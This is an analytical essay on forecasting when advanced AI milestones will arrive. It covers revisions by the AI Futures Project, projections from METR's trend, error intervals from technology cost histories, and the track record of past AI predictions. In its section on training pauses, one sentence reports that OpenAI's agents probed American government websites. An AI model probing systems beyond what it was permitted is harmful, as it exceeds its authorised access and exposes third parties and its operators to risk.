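In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model. The project says the new one still uses METR's trend to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive, but allows for slower growth in computing power and staff, and for AI that speeds up research. A second stage tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, until AI matches the best human researcher. The project calls this milestone a Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company no longer needs human researchers.

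The table lists the main revisions since then.

| Revision | Event | Old median | New median | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025, model | Full automation of coding | 2027–2028 | 2032 | Structure of the model |
| April 2026, Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | Data, doubling time, threshold |
| April 2026, Lifland | Automated Coder | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | Data, doubling time |
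| November 2026, Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | 2027 | Data on the pace of research |
| November 2026, Lifland | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2030 | 2027 | Data on the pace of research |

Only the old and new dates within a row are comparable, because the rows concern different people and milestones. The difference between 2032 and 2027 in the last column therefore does not show that a forecast moved earlier.

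The December change came mostly from modelling rather than events. The project had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. Kokotajlo said at the time that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the April changes. The new data were METR's larger task set and results for three more models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, which removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at a four-month doubling time.

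His new doubling time mattered about twice as much as the threshold. Late 2029 was almost four years away at the start of 2026. If the wait shrinks in proportion to the doubling time, cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 shortens the wait by 27%, or 13 months. Adding the six months from the threshold gives 19 months, close to the year and a half his date moved. Lifland's date was six years away, so his 18% cut in doubling time also removed about 13 months. His date also moved by roughly a year and a half, which leaves a few months for the other changes. These figures are approximate because the model's doubling times aren't constant.

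Kokotajlo's revision may count some evidence more than once. Opus 4.6 was one of the new data points, it helped to justify the shorter doubling time, and its "impressiveness" was his reason for lowering the threshold. Each step is defensible on its own, but a forecaster who lowers the threshold whenever a model does well will get earlier dates than the trend alone would justify.

In August the AI Futures Project added revenue and AI's effect on research to its evidence, and its dates became only slightly earlier (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The dates changed more in November, after METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used the study to calculate that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4%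 chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

They dated this one event with several metrics, which makes a fairer comparison than the table of unlike events.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, restricted to runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
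| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growing effect of each ECI point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

The dates span only about 16 months, but the methods share much of their evidence, most of it from inside Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among five independent forecasts would be. Adding one more condition to the full model, a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, made its date later.

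The speed-up of 1.7 is uncertain. METR's range for Anthropic's overall pace is 1.3 to 3. If AI caused 80% of the increase, its own effect would be between 1.2-fold and 2.1-fold, and the low end is no higher than the condition for May. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

The blogger Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, barring a slowdown. He suspects that some forecasters are overreacting to the report after failing to react to earlier signs. His view fits the evidence better than a confident forecast of 2027. The data justify an earlier date now than they did in August, but the median moved by about three years because of one heavily redacted study,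 and the next study may move it back.

The December and November revisions both depended on how much AI speeds up research before it can do the research alone. The project lowered its estimate of this effect in December and raised it in November. This effect is probably the input most worth measuring better. An earlier scoring of AI 2027, quoted on the blog Second Thoughts, had put it at only 17% of what the scenario predicted by then, compared with 80% for revenue. The November revision's date of 2027 is close to the August 2027 that the 2025 model gave for an easier milestone, but the older date came partly from a bug, so the similarity doesn't vindicate that model.

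### Two metrics and two thresholds

A forecast should give its date under at least two metrics and two thresholds, while keeping the event as constant as possible. For an AI that can finish long projects half the time, the forecast can use METR's tasks and OpenAI's research tasks as the metrics, and projects of one month and one year of work as the thresholds.

| Threshold | METR's tasks | OpenAI's research tasks |
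|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | Mid-2027 | Spring 2029 |
| 2,000 hours | Autumn 2028 | End of 2030 |

Changing the metric moves the date by about two years, and changing the threshold moves it by 15 to 18 months. A forecaster who published only "autumn 2028" would hide both choices. Publishing all four dates lets a reader who distrusts benchmarks use the right-hand column, and one who would set the threshold at a month of independent work use the top row.

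## Estimating the error of a long projection

Swapping metrics and inputs shows how far a projected date can move, but not how likely it is to move that far. A forecaster can estimate that likelihood by checking how similar projections turned out. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) gathered the cost histories of 66 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. For each past year, they used only the data available up to then to forecast costs in the years that followed.

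### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond assume that the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

Here μ is the average yearly change, called the drift, and n is the shock, with standard deviation K. The more common method fits a straight line to the logarithms and treats a bad year as a temporary departure from that line. In a random walk, the progress lost in a bad year stays lost unless an unusually good year makes up for it.

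The forecast extends the latest value at the average past rate, and it can go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate, which after τ years adds K²τ to the variance of the error. The forecaster has also estimated the drift from only m yearly changes. That estimate has a variance of K²/m, and the mistake grows with every year of the projection, which adds K²τ²/m. The total is

K² × (τ + τ²/m).

For short forecasts, most of the error comes from new shocks. Once the forecast period is longer than the historical record, uncertainty about the drift contributes more.

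In their main backtest, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each from six years of data. The errors grew with the forecast horizon τ as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond accounted for this by adding a correlation between successive shocks to the model, which nearly doubles the predicted variance of the errors when the record is long.

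For transistors, μ was −0.50 and K was 0.24 over a 38-year record, so the number of transistors a dollar bought doubled every 1.4 years. For a forecast 20 years ahead, τ + τ²/m is 20 + 400/37 = 30.8, and the correlation raises this to 57. Multiplying by K² and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 1.81. A roughly 95% interval extends two standard deviations, or 3.62, in each direction. Since e^3.62 is 37, the projected level could be 37 times too high or too low. At 0.50 a year, an error of 3.62 equals about seven years of progress.

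The last column of the table is more exact. It gives the years when the upper and lower edges of the interval reach the threshold.

| Years ahead | Projected growth | Error in the level, up to | Threshold reached after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12-fold | 4.5-fold | 3 to 9 years |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | 37-fold | 14 to 30 years |
| 40 | 490-million-fold | 400-fold | 30 to 55 years |

A threshold projected to arrive in 20 years could come six years early or ten years late, and one projected to arrive in 40 years could come ten years early or 15 years late. The possible delay is longer than the possible advance because uncertainty grows the further ahead the projection runs.

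These intervals are probably too narrow. Only nine of the 53 histories are long enough to test a 20-year forecast made from six years of data, and only one, the cost of American milk, can test a 40-year forecast. The last row therefore rests on the formula alone. At long range, progress tended to be a little slower than forecast, though the bias wasn't statistically significant for forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Farmer and Lafond also chose their technologies by whether costs fell over the whole record, so they dropped nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in 1970 couldn't have known to leave it out.

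### An interval for METR's trend

The same method can give an interval for the date when METR's 50% time horizon reaches 2,000 hours. The leading horizon was two seconds in early 2019 and about four minutes in March 2023. It did not change for a year, then reached one hour in February 2025 and 12 hours in February 2026. Over the whole period, its natural logarithm rose by an average of 1.43 a year, which is equivalent to doubling every 177 days. If the logarithm rose at a constant rate between 2019 and 2023, K is 0.91.

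With m = 7, the central date is autumn 2029. The 80% interval runs from spring 2028 to early 2033, and the 95% interval from August 2027 to mid-2039. Both intervals use Student's t distribution, which has wider tails than the normal, because seven changes give a poor estimate of K. They would be wider still if they included the correlation between shocks.

The three windows that METR uses for its trend gave dates from late 2027 to early 2030, so comparing windows covers much less than the full uncertainty. Someone who thinks the trend changed for good in 2024 will find autumn 2029 too late, and may be right. But with only three yearly changes since early 2023, the variance of the forecast error is infinite after allowing for the uncertainty in K. The case for the faster trend therefore has to come from knowing why the trend sped up.

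### Time or production

Some forecasters project costs against production instead of the calendar. Wright's law, which dates from 1936, has cost fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

cost = a × Q^(−w),

where Q is everything made so far and a and w are constants. Béla Nagy and colleagues (2013) tested this law against a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, and against several alternatives. Their summary, as quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), puts Wright's law first with Moore's "not far behind". Farmer and Lafond, whose data were very similar, call the result roughly a tie. They also criticise the study for using the straight-line method, which made its short-range forecasts less accurate.

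Moore's law and Wright's law perform about equally well because production of most of these technologies grew roughly exponentially. If Q grows as e^(gt), Wright's law gives a cost proportional to e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the errors of the two usually had the same sign and a similar size. Getting the same date from both therefore does little to confirm it.

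The choice between Wright's law and Moore's law matters when production changes pace. Suppose cumulative production has been doubling every two years and the doubling time then lengthens to four. Under Wright's law, costs would fall half as fast as before, while under Moore's law they would keep falling at the same rate. Spending on the leading AI clusters can't keep doubling every 13 months for long, so a forecaster who expects budgets to level off has some reason to prefer a law based on production, even though the two laws have performed about equally well so far.

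### What the interval leaves out

None of these intervals includes error in the threshold itself. In the transistor example, if the threshold is set a hundred times too low, the wait is nine years longer, which is about the longest delay in the 20-year interval. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain, from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, is wide enough to allow an error of that size in either direction.

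If errors in the threshold and the trend are independent, their variances add. Treating Carlsmith's range as two standard deviations either side of 10^15 gives a standard deviation of 2.3 in natural logarithms. Combining this with the trend's 1.81 gives a total standard deviation of 2.9, which widens the rough margin on a 20-year forecast from seven years to 12.

The meaning of the metric may also change. Farmer and Lafond's data include televisions, which improved so much that their price understates the progress. METR's doubling time got shorter when METR switched to a larger set of tasks, even though the models were the same.

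The error estimate partly accounts for ordinary breaks in trend, because some of the 53 histories contain them. But a trend can also break in a way its past gave no hint of, as world population did despite von Foerster's narrow margin of error. To check for this, Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, suggest imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would have survived. They judged that Moore's law needed little more than a market economy and no major catastrophe, whereas Hanson's growth modes conflicted with many plausible views of how technology and society develop. METR's trend looks more fragile than Moore's law on this test, since it depends on what a few companies choose to train.

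In 2026 some of those companies chose to pause some of their training. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a pause of several weeks in its higher-risk training environments. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed American government websites. By late November OpenAI had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

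These pauses were too short to show up in the trend. Two weeks is a tenth of a doubling at a 131-day doubling time, while METR's measurement of a single model can be off by a factor of two. Holding back a finished model makes progress on METR's chart look slower even if research continues.

A long pause would matter far more, but forecasters can't estimate its probability from past shocks, because a forecast may itself alarm people into slowing down. Lifland and colleagues assume no deliberate slowdown in their forecast for 2027, but they call for an industry-wide pause in the same post. If companies paused, the date would pass without showing that the model was wrong.

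It is better to give the date expected without a slowdown and the chance of a slowdown separately. A forecaster who sees a 60% chance of the event by the end of 2027 if nobody intervenes, and a 25% chance of an intervention that would prevent it, should put the overall chance at 45% (0.60 × 0.75).

### Ninety-five dated predictions

Forecasts of AI have a worse record than forecasts of cost. Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. A survey of many researchers and a guess by one journalist each counted as one prediction.

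The predicted dates were often 50 years apart, but many fell a similar number of years after the prediction was made. Human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away in 21 of the 62 predictions in one group and 13 of the 33 in the other. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. The best-known singularity forecasts also fit it. The midpoint of Vinge's window was 24 years away when he published it, as was Kurzweil's date, in 2005, for a machine that could pass for a person.

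One explanation for the cluster of forecasts about 20 years ahead is that such a date makes a forecaster's work seem relevant with little risk of being proved wrong during their career. Armstrong and Sotala call the cluster only weak evidence of this preference. The cluster does suggest that many forecasters chose dates by how far away AI felt, since a date based on a fixed threshold should get closer as the years pass.

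They also tested the Maes–Garreau law, the claim that forecasters expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these placed AI's arrival within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the data didn't support the claim.

The most quoted result in Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. The paper's 62 "experts" matched the 62 predictions labelled "expert authority", a label that described how someone had reached a prediction. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong supplied a new breakdown.

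| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, though the data are sparse. The table can't show which group is right, and researchers may have chosen to work on general AI because they already thought it was close.

Armstrong and Sotala's reason for expecting poor forecasts doesn't depend on the mistake. People become good at judgements when they make many similar ones and soon learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts human-level AI in 20 years gets no such feedback. Experts can also err in the same direction for decades. Farmer and Lafond show that American forecasts of the cost of nuclear power were consistently too low by a factor of about three.

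### Hardware and intelligence

How accurate the forecasts of Good, Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil look depends on whether one scores the hardware or the intelligence. The hardware verdicts in the table come from comparing each forecast with Carlsmith's and Epoch AI's figures for chips, not from an independent panel. The intelligence verdicts are judgements about the state of AI in November 2026.

| Forecast | Type | Verdict |
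|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965: ultraintelligent machine, probably by 2000 | Intelligence | Wrong |
| Moravec, 1988: 10^13 operations per second for $10,000 by 2020 or 2030 | Hardware | Right, met by 2020 |
| Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Intelligence | Open, with four years left |
| Moravec, 1998: 10^14 for $1,000 around 2030 | Hardware | On course for 2026 |
| Kurzweil, 2005: 10^16 for $1,000 around 2020 | Hardware | Wrong by a factor of 1,000 |
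| Kurzweil, 2005: working model of human intelligence from brain scans by the mid-2020s | Intelligence | Wrong |
| Kurzweil, 2005: computer that passes for a person by 2029 | Intelligence | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005: singularity in 2045 | Intelligence | Open |

Moravec's 1998 forecast is off by about four years over three decades, well inside the interval for transistors, though this comparison favors him because it counts only AI chips. Kurzweil's forecast is off by a factor of 1,000 after 15 years. That is too large to attribute to chance, since the interval reaches only a factor of 37 after 20 years. He had assumed that the trend itself would accelerate.

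Vinge has been right about the first half of his window, since nothing smarter than people arrived before 2005. That was the easy half.

Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between grind and insight helps explain the difference between the two types. Grind is progress through steady work by many people, which averages out to a fairly smooth trend. Insight means new ideas, which nobody can schedule. Forecasts of AI based on hardware predict grind, and Armstrong and Sotala accept them only if the forecaster shows that no new insight is needed.

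Insight can also arrive sooner than expected. Their example of an unpredictable insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and they took the conjecture's age as a hint that a proof probably wasn't close. In November 2026, thezvi reported that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved it.

### Errors in both directions

In the most detailed recent scoring, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored the 2025 predictions from their own *AI 2027* scenario and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They got this figure by averaging within categories of prediction first. Averaging over the individual predictions gave 75%, and the median was 84%. In July, with more data, they raised the overall figure to about 75%.

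The results varied widely by metric. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion several months later than predicted. Time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the group's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve the group had published, which contained an error.

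Dividing the remaining time by the pace gives a date. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, this would take 32 to 51 months, so the change would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved their own range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

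Nine months after that grading, METR's study of Anthropic made the scenario look too slow. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already speeding up progress by as much as the scenario had projected for five months later. Thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

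The 65% figure covered many metrics, while the five-month figure covers only AI's effect on research, which had been behind schedule in February. The scenario therefore didn't simply go from too fast to too slow.

Lifland and colleagues' most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large at less than 4%. A 4% event happens about once in 25 tries on average, so one case can't prove that the model's interval was too narrow. It is still a good reason to widen the interval, and Lifland and colleagues are looking for what the model got wrong.

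The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, said in 2026 that its median expert also seemed to be substantially underestimating progress, judging by recent benchmark results. Naam finds that forecasts of real work overestimate progress. Both can be right, since a forecaster can be too cautious about benchmarks while being too optimistic about what high scores mean for actual research.

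### Few independent cases

A few historical data series can produce thousands of backtests. Farmer and Lafond's method produces 528 forecasts from 38 years of transistor data, but neighbouring forecasts share most of their data, so one unusual decade would make many of them inaccurate at once. To account for this, they compared their results with simulated data that overlapped in the same way.

Forecasts of AI also overlap. Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil all relied on the growth of computer hardware, so their successes and failures are weaker evidence than three independent cases would be. Most of the 15 failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's data date from before the 1980s and 1990s slump in AI research, and probably reflected the optimism of their time. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) studied five cases in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, but one,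 John Searle's Chinese Room, is a philosophical argument with no date to check.

Many of the forecasters who shortened their dates in November 2026 were reacting to the same METR study. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes them as a small community whose premises others still dispute. Even with the same evidence, Lifland and colleagues gave estimates ranging from 35% to 65% for the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

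Ten cases are often too few to expose an overconfident forecaster. If someone's 80% intervals contain the true date only 60% of the time, they would still get eight or more right in ten independent cases about one time in six. For the singularity, there are no cases at all. Short-range predictions such as those in *AI 2027* can supply some within a year or two, but they test how well someone forecasts revenue and benchmark scores, not the step from those metrics to the event.
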